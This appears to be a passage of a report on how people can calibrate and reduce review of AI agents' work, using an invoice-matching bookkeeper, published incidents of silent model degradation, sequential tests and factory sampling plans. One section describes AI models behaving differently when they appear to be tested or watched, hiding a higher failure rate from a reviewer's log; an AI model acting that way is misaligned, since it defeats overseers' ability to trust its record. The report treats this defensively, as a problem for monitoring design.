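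Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, because they hold that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard is too strict when the same system does both tasks. Partial pooling, which counts results on one task as weaker evidence about another, requires some carry-over unless AI systems' accuracies on the two tasks are uncorrelated. Suppose that the accuracies vary equally widely and have a correlation of 0.3, so that systems that are good at one task tend to be somewhat better at the other. A user who raises her estimate of a system's accuracy on the first task by 10 points should then raise her estimate for the second by about 3.

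The participants' carry-over would therefore have been reasonable if they expected a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, and nothing they knew ruled that out. It misled them because the experiment gave everyone all three accuracy levels, so the next task had an average accuracy of 45% after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. Participants had no way of knowing that good performance on one task predicted worse performance on the next.

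Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' theorem required. Suppose a user expects an accuracy of 70%, as firmly as if she had already seen ten results, and then sees three right answers out of ten. Beta-binomial updating would lower her estimate to 50%, but updating half as far would lower it only to 60%. Slow updating makes a bad starting estimate last longer. It also affects what people do, because participants who gave higher estimates were more likely to let the assistant answer.

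### Estimates that never moved

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), an August reanalysis of the data, found that 67.3% of estimates stayed exactly the same after a new result. Across all estimates, people moved 0.49 times as far as Bayes' theorem required. Among the estimates that changed, the figure was 0.95, which suggests that the average is low mainly because people often don't adjust at all, rather than because everyone adjusts too little each time.

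Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people learn properly whenever they notice a result, because selecting the estimates that changed also tends to select the larger changes. Someone whose opinion rises by 2 points after each success, but who answers in round tens, may repeat the same number four times and then jump by 10. Rounding alone shouldn't halve the average adjustment, since the jumps eventually make up for the repeated answers, but ten results per task may be too few for this to happen.

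Some people seem to have learned nothing, or at least reported no learning. Those who never changed an estimate within any of the three tasks were off by about 30 points on average at both the start and the end of a task. Everyone else's average error fell from about 31 points to 21, though both groups had seen equally surprising results.

The way to correct a user's trust depends on this distinction. A running count of errors on each task may help a user who doesn't notice individual results. One who notices them but gives them too little weight needs to work out what the count implies, or collect more results.

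These experiments are less informative about very reliable agents. For the bookkeeper, the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 2% determines whether a check is worth making, but it is only 1.5 points on the participants' scale. Fewer than a quarter of their estimates changed by five points or more.

### Checking the wrong outputs

A user can know an agent's overall failure rate and still check the wrong outputs. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent converts currencies on 500 invoices and looks for duplicates among 500 others. She finds conversions harder, so she expects the agent to make more mistakes on them. But it gets 0.2% of conversions wrong and misjudges 3% of the possible duplicates. With her usual costs and detection rate, the average totals are:

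| What she checks | Review rate | Cost of checks | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversions only | 50% | $2,000 | $6,080 | $8,080 |
| Possible duplicates only | 50% | $2,000 | $1,600 | $3,600 |
| Everything | 100% | $4,000 | $1,280 | $5,280 |
| Nothing | 0% | $0 | $6,400 | $6,400 |

If she chooses what to review by her own sense of difficulty, she does worse than if she reviewed nothing. A manager who knew only that she reviewed half of the agent's work couldn't distinguish this policy from the best one in the table.

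A reviewer who carries her trust or distrust over from one task to another can make mistakes in both directions. After 200 clean invoices, she may check too few credit notes. After several bad expense claims, she may check too many invoices. She will tend to notice that she is checking too many invoices, because the extra checks show her that they are fine. She is less likely to notice that she is checking too few credit notes, because she learns nothing from the ones she skips. Dreyfuss and Raux found the opposite problem in their model of adoption, where undue pessimism can last because someone who refuses to use an AI system never discovers that it is good.

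People distinguish between tasks when the consequences are obvious. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports on 20 students who used one general-purpose agent for five tasks. They trusted it least with drafting emails, where their average wish to approve its actions was 4.65, compared with 2.50 to 2.85 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. The study attributes this to their discomfort with actions they couldn't take back. Under the break-even rule, a larger possible loss justifies more checking. But the students' caution doesn't show that they knew where the agent was most likely to fail, and a user who judges tasks only by their consequences could still miss frequent errors in work that seems routine.

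The bookkeeper can test her expectations by checking a random sample of each task type, including those that seem too easy to need it. At the 3% failure rate, checking 20 possible duplicates would have only a 38% chance of finding an error. Checking 100 would have a 91% chance and cost $400, much less than the $2,800 she loses on average by leaving all 500 unchecked.

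## Which changes make an old record out of date?

The bookkeeper's results from last spring may no longer apply, even if she has given her agent only ordinary invoices for a year. The agent made those 200 clean matches with a particular model, instructions and tools, on documents that suppliers and the bank laid out in a certain way. The results also depended on how she gave the agent its tasks. In the first month she attached the purchase orders and explained how to treat discounts, but by the sixth she may just be typing "match these".

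A change in any of these can raise the failure rate, but a change in permissions can matter even if the rate stays the same. When the agent could only suggest matches, a wrong one cost perhaps $20 to fix, and the break-even failure rate was 25%. Once the agent can send payments itself, a wrong match costs $400 and the break-even rate falls to 1.25%.

### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

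*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) counts a past test result as evidence only if it is both valid and applicable. A result is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and applicable if the present system and circumstances still meet the conditions under which it was obtained. Suppose an agent was evaluated on version 17 of its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. After a move to version 18, the evaluation is still valid but may not apply, even if nobody has shown that version 18 is worse. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed, such as when a trading agent tested in calm markets is used in turbulent ones.

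Most changes are harmless, so Shajari's design records what each piece of evidence depended on and re-examines only the evidence that a change affects. When an agent changes, the design lets the owner withdraw its authority until new test results come in, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the old evidence explicitly covered that kind of change. For instance, if an update replaced only the agent's currency converter, the bookkeeper could go back to checking foreign invoices but not domestic ones.

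Shajari tested the design on scenarios in one simulated trading system, so there is evidence that programmers can build it but not that it prevents losses in practice. The design also responds only to changes that somebody has noticed, which is a serious gap for anyone who rents an agent from a provider. Shajari treats detecting unknown changes as an open problem.

### Changes that users didn't know about

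In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining of worse answers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on the company's status page, reports that one bug degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's output from August 5 to September 4. The company opened an incident about four weeks after the bug began. It eventually traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted text as the models produced it, and a compiler bug affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

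The model's name stayed the same throughout, so even a user who had logged it would have seen no change. A fault can also matter without affecting most requests. If a fault affects 16% of requests, and an agent fails on 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest, the agent's overall failure rate is about 2%, which is above the bookkeeper's break-even rate.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's explanation quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). This ability to recover may also have protected some users. A programming agent that writes a bad line can run the tests and try again, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier may not get a second attempt.

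The faults of spring 2026 lay in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming agent:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, because long waits had made the program look frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
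- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. The company had tested this for weeks without seeing any harm, but a broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic told users about the first change in a message inside the program, and most kept the new default. The bug in the second change got past human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. Staff had trouble reproducing it because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions, and they took more than a week to find the cause.

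These changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API. A record therefore applies to a whole product, and the same model may perform differently in another program. Staying with an older model didn't protect users either, because the April 16 instruction, which arrived on the same day as the new Opus 4.7, also made the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 worse at programming.

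Users noticed that something was wrong before Anthropic could confirm it. Fortune (2026) reported that some had canceled subscriptions, and that a senior executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". But people also complain about agents that haven't changed, and Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early reports from the usual variation in feedback. A user who has only an impression of decline will also find it hard to tell whether the agent has changed.

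*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions. Both later cases involve Anthropic because it published detailed accounts, which doesn't mean that its products get worse more often than others. Nobody outside the providers knows how many faults began and ended without a published account.

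### What survives an upgrade

Providers announce new models, so a user usually knows about an upgrade. She will find it harder to tell whether the agent's old record still applies, because a model that is better on average can fail on tasks where the old one didn't.

Suppose that out of 1,000 invoices, 100 involve part payments and 50 involve discounts for early payment. The old version gets ten of the part payments wrong and everything else right. The bookkeeper knows this and checks all 100 part payments for $400. She misses two errors, which cost another $800, so her total is $1,200. The new version gets every part payment right but makes mistakes on five of the discounts, so it fails half as often. If she keeps checking part payments, she spends $400, finds nothing and loses $2,000 to the five errors, which doubles her total to $2,400. If she checks the discounts instead, her total falls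 to $600.

In September 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, complained about the new Astra model. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) relays a statement by the product's head. Some "skills", which are stored instructions for particular jobs, dated from earlier models. Astra used them too often, or they kept it from checking its own work, so instructions that had helped to produce a good record became a source of errors. OpenAI also found misconfigured servers and an optional experiment that could make the agent stop early or answer old messages. The experiment affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, so two people with the same model and settings could have had different agents.

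An upgrade rarely makes the old record worthless. One way to account for it is to estimate the chance that it has made the record irrelevant. The bookkeeper expects a failure rate of 0.5% from the old version. She would expect 5% from an agent she has never tried, though she gives that estimate only as much weight as 20 results. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the old record is irrelevant, she should expect a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%, and she can still leave the matches unchecked. If she puts the chance above about one in six, the expected rate exceeds 1.25% and she should go back to checking.

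If she gives even odds that the old record still applies, she should expect an error rate of 2.75%. Assuming her checks miss nothing, 18 clean results from the new version would bring that below 1.25%, compared with about 60 if she had thrown the old record away. The old results help because each new success makes it more likely that they still apply.

This shortcut is unreliable if the new failures are concentrated in one kind of invoice, since 18 ordinary invoices have a 40% chance of including no early-payment discounts. Rerunning old invoices with confirmed answers is a better test, provided she selects them by kind so that the rarer ones are well represented. If the new version fails on a tenth of the discounts, 200 invoices in the usual mix would include about ten discounts and have a 65% chance of revealing the problem. A set with 50 discounts would have a 99% chance. If she has no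 confirmed answers but can still run the old version, she can give both versions the same new invoices and check only those where they disagree, though she will miss any errors they share.

### Discounting old results

A user can account for unannounced changes by giving older results less weight. If she counts each result half as much after six months, she is in effect assuming an even chance of an important change in any six-month period.

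With a half-life of six months, the bookkeeper's 200 clean, confirmed matches count as 100 results six months after she stops checking and as 50 after a year. With a uniform prior, the failure rate she expects from the agent rises over that year from 0.5% to 1% and then to 1.9%. It passes the break-even rate after about eight months, although she has seen no errors and knows of no change. To keep it below that rate, she needs about nine new clean results a month, which cost $36 to check. With a half-life of one month, she would need 54 a month.

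Few users have data for choosing a half-life, so it is worth trying more than one, as with the weights for related tasks. Discounting also reduces the weight of failures along with successes. If the agent once paid a supplier twice and nobody found out why, that error shouldn't count for less just because it is two years old. Gradual discounting also handles sudden changes badly, because the day after a harmful update, results from before the update still have almost their full weight.

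### Noticing that an agent has become worse

A user who still checks a sample of outputs will eventually catch an error if the agent gets worse. Suppose the agent's failure rate jumps from 0.5% to 5% while the bookkeeper is checking one match in ten and catching 80% of the errors in those she checks. The chance that any given match is wrong, that she checks it and that she notices is

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.004

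So she waits 250 matches on average for the first caught error, and by then the agent has made about 12 errors. One time in twenty, she waits about 750 matches, and the agent makes about 35 errors in that time.

If the agent's failure rate rises more sharply, she catches an error sooner, but the agent has made just as many by then. She has an 8% chance of catching each error, so the agent makes about 12 before she catches the first, whatever the failure rate. If the rate jumps to 20%, that happens after about 62 matches instead of 250. Only a higher review rate or detection rate reduces the number of errors made before she catches one.

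Some faults end before a light sample can expose them. Anthropic's word limit lasted four days. At 12,000 invoices a year, the agent would match about 130 in that time. If the fault raised its failure rate to 5%, the bookkeeper would have a 41% chance of catching at least one error.

A caught error doesn't prove that anything has changed, because even at the old failure rate the user would catch one error in every 2,500 matches. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a running test for telling a real decline from bad luck. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for factory inspection. The user keeps a score that goes up with each error she catches and down with each clean result, and the test signals a decline when the score passes a limit.

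The step sizes come from comparing the two failure rates. At the old rate, 0.4% of the bookkeeper's checks find an error, and at the new rate 4% do, so a caught error is ten times as likely if the agent has become worse. A clean result is only slightly less likely, at 96% compared with 99.6%. On a logarithmic scale, one caught error counts as much as about 60 clean results. She therefore adds 60 points for each caught error and subtracts one for each clean result, but never lets the score fall below zero. If she sets the limit just above 60, the alarm sounds when she catches a second error within 60 checks of the first.

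| When she reacts | Average checks between false alarms, at a 0.5% failure rate | Average checks to a true alarm, at a 5% failure rate | Matches by then, if she checks one in ten | Errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first caught error | 250 | 25 | 250 | about 12 |
| When the score passes 60 | about 1,420 | about 52 | about 520 | about 26 |

The rule that the score never falls below zero is essential. Without it, 1,000 clean checks would leave her score at −1,000, and if the agent then broke down completely, she would have to catch 18 errors before the alarm sounded. People who think one or two mistakes hardly matter after such a long good run are in effect letting the score fall below zero. A long record is evidence of how often the agent used to fail, but it should not delay finding out that the failure rate has changed.

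Whether to wait for the second error depends on what an alarm costs. If the bookkeeper responds to each alarm with $200 of extra checks, reacting to the first error costs her about $800 more a year in false alarms. Waiting for the second costs her about $5,000 more each time the agent gets worse. She should therefore react to the first error if she expects the agent to get worse at least once every six years or so. A firm that has to halt production to investigate would set a higher limit.

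She may notice a change sooner by tracking things the software records for every output, such as how many steps the agent takes or whether it tests its work. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions with programming agents and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit. If that share rose to half, a few dozen episodes would be enough to show it, even if no one had caught an error. The measure would have been relevant to the Codex problem, in which old skills kept the model from checking its work. But a change in the share shows only that the agent is working differently, and a new version's different way of working may be better.

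### When lighter review changes the results

Deciding to check less can itself make the old record out of date, because the record comes from a time when everyone involved expected checks.

If the bookkeeper stops checking invoices under $1,000, a supplier who finds out can add $50 to each small invoice or split a large one in two. The agent still matches invoices to payments as well as before, but more of the invoices it reads are now padded or split. The bookkeeper's staff may also respond by sending the agent the untidy cases they used to sort out themselves.

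Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who repeatedly relies on an informant without knowing whether he is a friend who shares her interests or an enemy who gains by misleading her. An enemy has reason to tell the truth while little is at stake, because each truthful report makes her more willing to rely on him later. He deceives her once the stakes are high enough to justify losing his reputation.

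A record built up this way can be worthless for predicting what happens when more is at stake. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is a 5% chance that a supplier is dishonest, and that a dishonest one would behave perfectly on small invoices until he could cheat on a $20,000 one. Honest and dishonest suppliers are then equally likely to send 200 correct small invoices, so after receiving them she should still think there is a 5% chance that he is dishonest. Another 2,000 would not change that. The earlier calculations don't apply here, because they assumed that the agent's failures don't depend on who is looking or how much is at stake.

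Sobel's model concerns people with motives, but the record has the same problem if an agent behaves differently under review for any other reason. Researchers have found that some AI models act differently when they appear to be being tested. If the bookkeeper's agent failed 0.5% of the time when a person was visibly approving each match and 3% of the time otherwise, a record made while she approved every match would not show the higher rate. If she then approved only one match in ten, and the agent could tell which ones, the overall failure rate would be 2.75%, but her log would still fit a rate of 0.5% and CUSUM would not detect the increase.

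She can avoid this by randomly selecting matches to check after the agent has finished them, so that nothing about a match reveals in advance whether she will check it. The checked matches then have the same failure rate as the unchecked ones. With her usual detection rate, she would find errors in about 2.4% of the matches she checked, instead of 0.4%. For payments that leave at once, though, she would learn of the errors only after the money had gone.

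## How can review be reduced in steps and restored?

If the bookkeeper decides to check fewer matches, she has to choose how many to check, and she should decide in advance what would make her check them all again. Factory inspectors have followed written rules for both decisions since the 1940s. Like her, they check a stream of mostly good items from a source that can go wrong at any time.

### Dodge's sampling plan

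Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for inspecting continuous production in 1943. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the steps. The inspector checks every item until a chosen number in a row, *i*, are free of defects. After that he checks only a random fraction, *f*. As soon as he finds a defect, he goes back to checking every item until another *i* in a row are free of defects.

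Suppose the bookkeeper sets *i* at 50 and *f* at 10%, and the agent gets 1% of matches wrong. She needs 65 checks on average to see 50 clean matches in a row. She then gets through another 1,000 matches on average, checking 100 of them, before she finds an error. So she checks 165 matches in every 1,065, or about 16%. If the agent fails 5% of the time, full checking lasts for 240 matches on average and sampling for only 200, and she checks 59% of the total. The general formula is

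share checked in the long run = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)^*i*)

A worse agent therefore gets more checks, even though nobody has estimated its failure rate. The plan also limits the errors left in the books, because she corrects the ones she finds. With these settings, the share of wrong matches left in the books peaks at about 2.2%, when the agent fails 4% of the time. If it fails more often, she spends so much of her time on full checking that fewer errors remain. These figures are long-run averages. In simulations, Mayureesawan found such formulas accurate for runs of at least 2,000 items, which is two months of work for a firm with 1,000 matches a month.

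The formula assumes that the inspector notices every defect. If she catches only a fraction *d* of them, *p* × *d* replaces *p*, and she reduces her checks too soon. With an agent that fails 5% of the time, she would check 46% of matches if she caught 80% of errors, but only 19% if she caught 30%. In the second case, about 4.7% of the matches in the books would be wrong, more than twice the plan's intended limit.

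It also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that one result has no bearing on the next. Derman, Johns and Lieberman call this condition statistical control in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still limits the remaining defects without this condition, but at a different level. For the bookkeeper, the worst case is an agent that makes no errors while she checks everything and only errors once she starts to sample. She would start sampling after 50 matches, and an average of nine wrong ones would get past her before she checked one, leaving nine errors in 60 matches, or 15%.

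Other plans limit the errors that remain even when the failure rate changes. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes one that the US Census Bureau used to control errors in coding and punching cards. Under this plan, the bookkeeper would check one match at random from each group of ten. Each time she had found two errors, she would count how many groups it had taken. If it took 144 or more, she would carry on sampling. If it took fewer, say 60, she would check every match in the next 84 groups to bring the total to 144, and then start again. If she noticed every error in the matches she checked, at most 1.25% of matches would stay wrong on average, whatever the pattern of failures. Girshick warns that this is only an average, so errors could still cluster and make some batches very bad.

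A US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, adds conditions on the production process. Inspectors may begin sampling only if all the items have the same design and come from stable production. They must return to full inspection if that stops being true, or if production halts for more than three working days, even if they have found no defect. An agent's user could likewise return to full review when the agent gets a new model or a new set of tools. The standard also allows sampling only where there are enough people, space and equipment to resume full inspection when required. A firm that gives its bookkeeper a second job as soon as she starts sampling fails that condition, because nobody will have time to check everything when the agent gets worse.

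Engineers have also made less strict versions of the plan. ASTM, a standards organization, describes one called CSP-2, in which a single defect doesn't bring back full inspection. The inspector decides whether to resume it based on how many clean items separate two defects in the sample. Another version, CSP-T, lowers the sampling rate in several steps as good results continue.

### Switching rules for batches

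Where goods arrive in batches, inspectors often use the international standard ISO 2859-1, which descends from another US military standard, as Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, recounts. The inspector examines a sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch. The results determine how strictly he treats the next one. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the rules as they stood before the latest edition:

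| Present inspection | Changes to | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reduced | A running score for good batches reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Normal | One batch fails |
| Normal | Tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened | Sampling stops | Five batches fail |

An amendment from ISO (2011) allows ten accepted batches in a row to replace the score of 30 if the authority in charge approves. A producer therefore earns reduced inspection slowly but loses it after one bad batch. Dodge's plan has no equivalent of the last row, so the bookkeeper could go on correcting a bad agent's work for years. At some point she should stop sampling and find out what is wrong.

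ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (third edition, 2026) adds a further reduction in inspection, in which the inspector skips randomly chosen batches. Both the producer and the product have to qualify first. The rules apply separately to each producer and each production process, so a good record on one product line doesn't relax inspection of another.

Part of the purpose, according to ISO, is to put "economic and psychological pressure" on producers to keep up their quality. A supplier whose goods are returned has a reason to improve them, but an agent's provider won't notice that one customer has started to check more. The switching rules still protect the bookkeeper, but they don't put pressure on the provider, so she has to improve the agent's instructions herself.

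### Supervision task by task

A medical trainee may be ready for one task long before another. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors decide how much supervision a trainee needs separately for each "entrustable professional activity", a unit of work that they can hand over once the trainee has shown enough competence. On the scale that grew out of this proposal, a trainee at first only observes, then does the task with a supervisor in the room, then with a supervisor who can come quickly if called, then unsupervised, and finally supervises others.

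This suits an agent's user in one respect, since the bookkeeper can keep credit notes under full review while she samples ordinary invoices. The middle of the scale fits less well. A supervisor down the corridor is useful only if the trainee recognizes when she needs help, and an agent that gives a wrong answer with complete confidence won't ask for it. An update can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas a trainee remains the same person.

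There is limited evidence that doctors choose the right level of supervision, because it is hard to trace harm to a patient to a decision about a trainee. In a randomized trial at a Boston teaching hospital, Finn and colleagues (2018) had senior doctors join trainees' rounds more often than usual, and medical errors did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and it tested more supervision for everyone rather than decisions about particular trainees and tasks. Still, it gives a user little reason to assume that more supervision always catches more errors.

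### Proposals for agents

The Digital Apprentice, the system that Weber and Taneja proposed in June 2026, also treats each skill separately. An agent starts by watching. It then writes drafts, all of which a supervisor reviews. Next it produces work that a person approves before it affects anything outside, and in the last stage it acts alone under monitoring. To move up, it must need few corrections, and fewer than it needed three batches earlier. If the firm has a reliable automatic scorer, enough outputs must also score well. A person must then record her approval. Demotion is automatic, and the agent has to meet all the conditions again to move back up.

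Slow promotion and quick demotion make sense where errors are much worse than extra checks, but the details of this rule would cause problems. Read literally, it could never promote an agent that needed no corrections in any batch, because that agent's correction rate can't fall below zero, though it might promote one that improved from 10% to 3%. Demotion depends partly on people's corrections, which stay rare in the last stage because hardly anyone is reviewing the work, so it has to rely mostly on the automatic checks.

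Weber and Taneja's pilot did not test these rules, because no agent moved up or down a stage during it. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and another scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 when the system was given an expert's methods in structured form. Weber and Taneja did not report margins of error.

In October 2026, Khan and K S, engineers at Intel, proposed evidence gates for programming agents as part of their Soei system. At the lowest levels, a person applies or approves each change. At the next level, the agent hands back finished work and the person reviews only what lacks independent proof, such as a test run after the last edit. Above that, people audit samples, and at the top the agent releases software by itself within set limits. An agent qualifies separately for each class of task and returns to a lower level if its results worsen,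 for instance after a change of model.

Review thus depends on evidence about each piece of work as well as on the agent's history, which is an advantage over counting approvals. But the gates are far from ready for use. Khan and K S propose that before people only audit samples, at least 95% of the tasks an agent marks as complete should have proof. In their 45 sessions, all from one developer, only 42% did. The prototype also records only that a check ran, so a failed test counts as proof. They acknowledge that this must be fixed before any level above approval can be used. The prototype also only observes agents and does not enforce any gate.

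Taneja and Weber's approval gate and Jarmak's rules for programming agents also keep some actions under review however good the agent's record is, and the ISO standard has a separate clause for critical classes of defect. As with the $200,000 loss, no realistic record could show that such failures are rare enough. A permanent approval requirement still depends on how well the person reviews each action, so a limit the software cannot exceed is safer where possible.

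None of these proposals includes a comparison between users who followed its rules and users who didn't. The factory plans do have known mathematical properties, so the bookkeeper can calculate how they would perform at different failure rates. She would have to set most of the thresholds for the agents' tiers and gates herself.

### Choosing which outputs to check

A random one-in-ten sample is as likely to include a routine $40 invoice as a confusing $4,000 one. If something about the outputs indicates how likely each is to be wrong, the user can catch more errors with the same number of checks by reviewing the outputs most likely to be wrong.

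Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent had to find the evidence, give a verdict and state its confidence as a percentage. The system accepted verdicts above a certain confidence and sent the rest to a clinician. The overall success rate is then

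share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy

The researchers set each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The results had to support a success rate of 76% at 95% confidence. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

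However, no clinician actually reviewed anything. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would be right 90% of the time, and the comparison depends heavily on that assumption.

| Assumed accuracy of the reviewer | Cases GPT-5.4 sends to review | Cases Sonnet 5 sends to review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
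| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The difference between the agents almost disappears with a perfect reviewer, but with a poor one, more than two-thirds of GPT-5.4's cases need review. The calculation assumes the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. The cases an agent is unsure about are probably harder for people too, so the true figure could be higher.

Part of the difference also comes from how agents state their confidence. Many use only a few round numbers, so the threshold can move only in large jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Testing on fresh cases exposed unreliable thresholds. When the researchers chose thresholds that only just met the target on the first half of the cases, fewer than half of those thresholds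 met it on the second half. With a safety margin of five percentage points, 95% did.

A target of 76% would be useless for paying suppliers, but even a weak confidence signal can help the bookkeeper decide which matches to check. Suppose her agent fails 1% of the time, and its confidence separates right from wrong matches as well as Sonnet 5's did. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, the least confident fifth of matches would contain about 43% of the errors and have a failure rate of 2.1%. With GPT-5.4's weaker signal, that fifth would contain 31% of the errors and have a failure rate of 1.6%. Both rates are above her break-even rate of 1.25%, so she should check that fifth and could leave most of the rest unchecked.

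### Why some checks must stay random

If she checks only doubtful matches, she learns nothing about the errors the agent makes with confidence. Suppose she checks the 200 most doubtful of a month's 1,000 matches and finds four errors. She catches 80% of errors, so the group probably contained about five. If she assumes the other 800 matches are fine, she will estimate the failure rate at 0.5%.

Now suppose she also checks 40 of those 800 at random, for $160, and finds one error. Each of the 40 represents 20 matches, so she counts that error as 20. Adding the four she found among the doubtful matches brings the total to 24, and allowing for the errors she misses raises it to 30. The estimated failure rate is now 3%, six times the estimate without the random checks. One error in 40 is a very rough guide, but it is enough to make her look further, and she would have had no warning without the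 random checks.

She has to record which checks were random, because this calculation doesn't work on a log that mixes them with checks of doubtful matches. The sample should also cover every kind of match, including those that have always been correct. Girshick notes that his plans always require some inspection, however good the product is. The sampling rate determines how quickly the inspector notices a change. A user who lets it fall to zero can regain confidence only by starting over.

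### Letting software do the checking

An automated check can be worthwhile at much lower failure rates than review by hand because it costs almost nothing to run. Suppose a program compares each match with earlier payments and flags possible errors. It costs two cents a match and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones, which the bookkeeper then examines at $4 each. The average cost is about 22 cents a match. If the program catches 60% of errors, and she recognizes every real error it flags, it breaks even when the agent gets 0.09% of matches wrong, or roughly one in 1,100. She should run it on every match, even when the agent is far too reliable for checking by hand to be worthwhile.

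A program that reviews the work doesn't tire, and Anthropic's classifier stopped most of the dangerous commands that its 1,053 human testers approved. But a program repeats the same mistake every time, so it can miss a whole kind of error that a person reading a random sample might notice. Its detection rate needs to be measured as much as a human reviewer's does, with seeded errors or later outcomes. Updating the program makes its own record out of date.

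With an agent that fails 1% of the time, the program would leave a failure rate of 0.4%, made up of errors that no simple comparison reveals. She may therefore catch only half of them instead of 80%. This would raise her break-even rate to 2% and make routine checks by hand even less worthwhile. She should still check a small random sample of the matches that the program has passed, without looking at its results.

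Not every job allows review to be reduced this way. Reid and colleagues call software engineering more the exception than the rule, because a program can test whether code works. A program can confirm that an invoice and a payment show the same amount, but not that the firm received the goods.

### A policy for the invoices

The bookkeeper can combine these rules into a policy. Her firm makes 1,000 matches a month. As before, a check costs $4, a missed error costs $400, and a check has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one.

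- She approves every change to a supplier's bank details and every payment above $5,000 herself, permanently. The bank enforces the second rule by refusing larger transfers without a second signature.
- For any new type of task, she checks every match until 100 in a row are clean.
- She then checks one match in ten, chosen at random after the agent has finished, as well as any that the automated check flags.
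- If she finds an error in the random sample, she returns to full checking for that type of task until another 100 in a row are clean.
- If she finds five errors before she gets to 100, she stops using the agent for that task until somebody has found the cause.
- She also returns to full checking after a change of model, tools or instructions, unless the new version has first passed a test on old invoices with confirmed answers.

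The figure of 100 comes from her costs. Her checks pay for themselves only if at least one in 100 finds an error. If she starts from a uniform prior, she should expect a lower error rate than that after about 100 clean results. A firm whose errors cost more would need a longer run of clean results.

The table shows the average monthly cost of her checks and the remaining errors if the agent's failure rate stays constant. It leaves out the automated check and the rule about five errors.

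| Failure rate | She checks nothing | She checks everything | She follows the policy | Share checked under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,000 | $4,400 | $2,340 | 14% |
| 1% | $4,000 | $4,800 | $4,160 | 20% |
| 2% | $8,000 | $5,600 | $7,140 | 36% |
| 5% | $20,000 | $8,000 | $9,580 | 87% |

The policy is never the cheapest choice, because if she knew the failure rate, she would save the most by checking either everything or nothing. But she doesn't know the rate, and it can change. In these four cases, the policy costs at most about $1,600 a month more than the cheapest choice, while checking nothing could cost her $12,000 more.

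The rule about five errors separates good agents from bad ones quite sharply. If an agent fails 0.5% of the time, she has about a 33% chance of seeing an error before she reaches 100 clean matches, so the chance that this happens five times in a row is only 0.4%. If an agent fails 5% of the time, the chance of five in a row is 92%.

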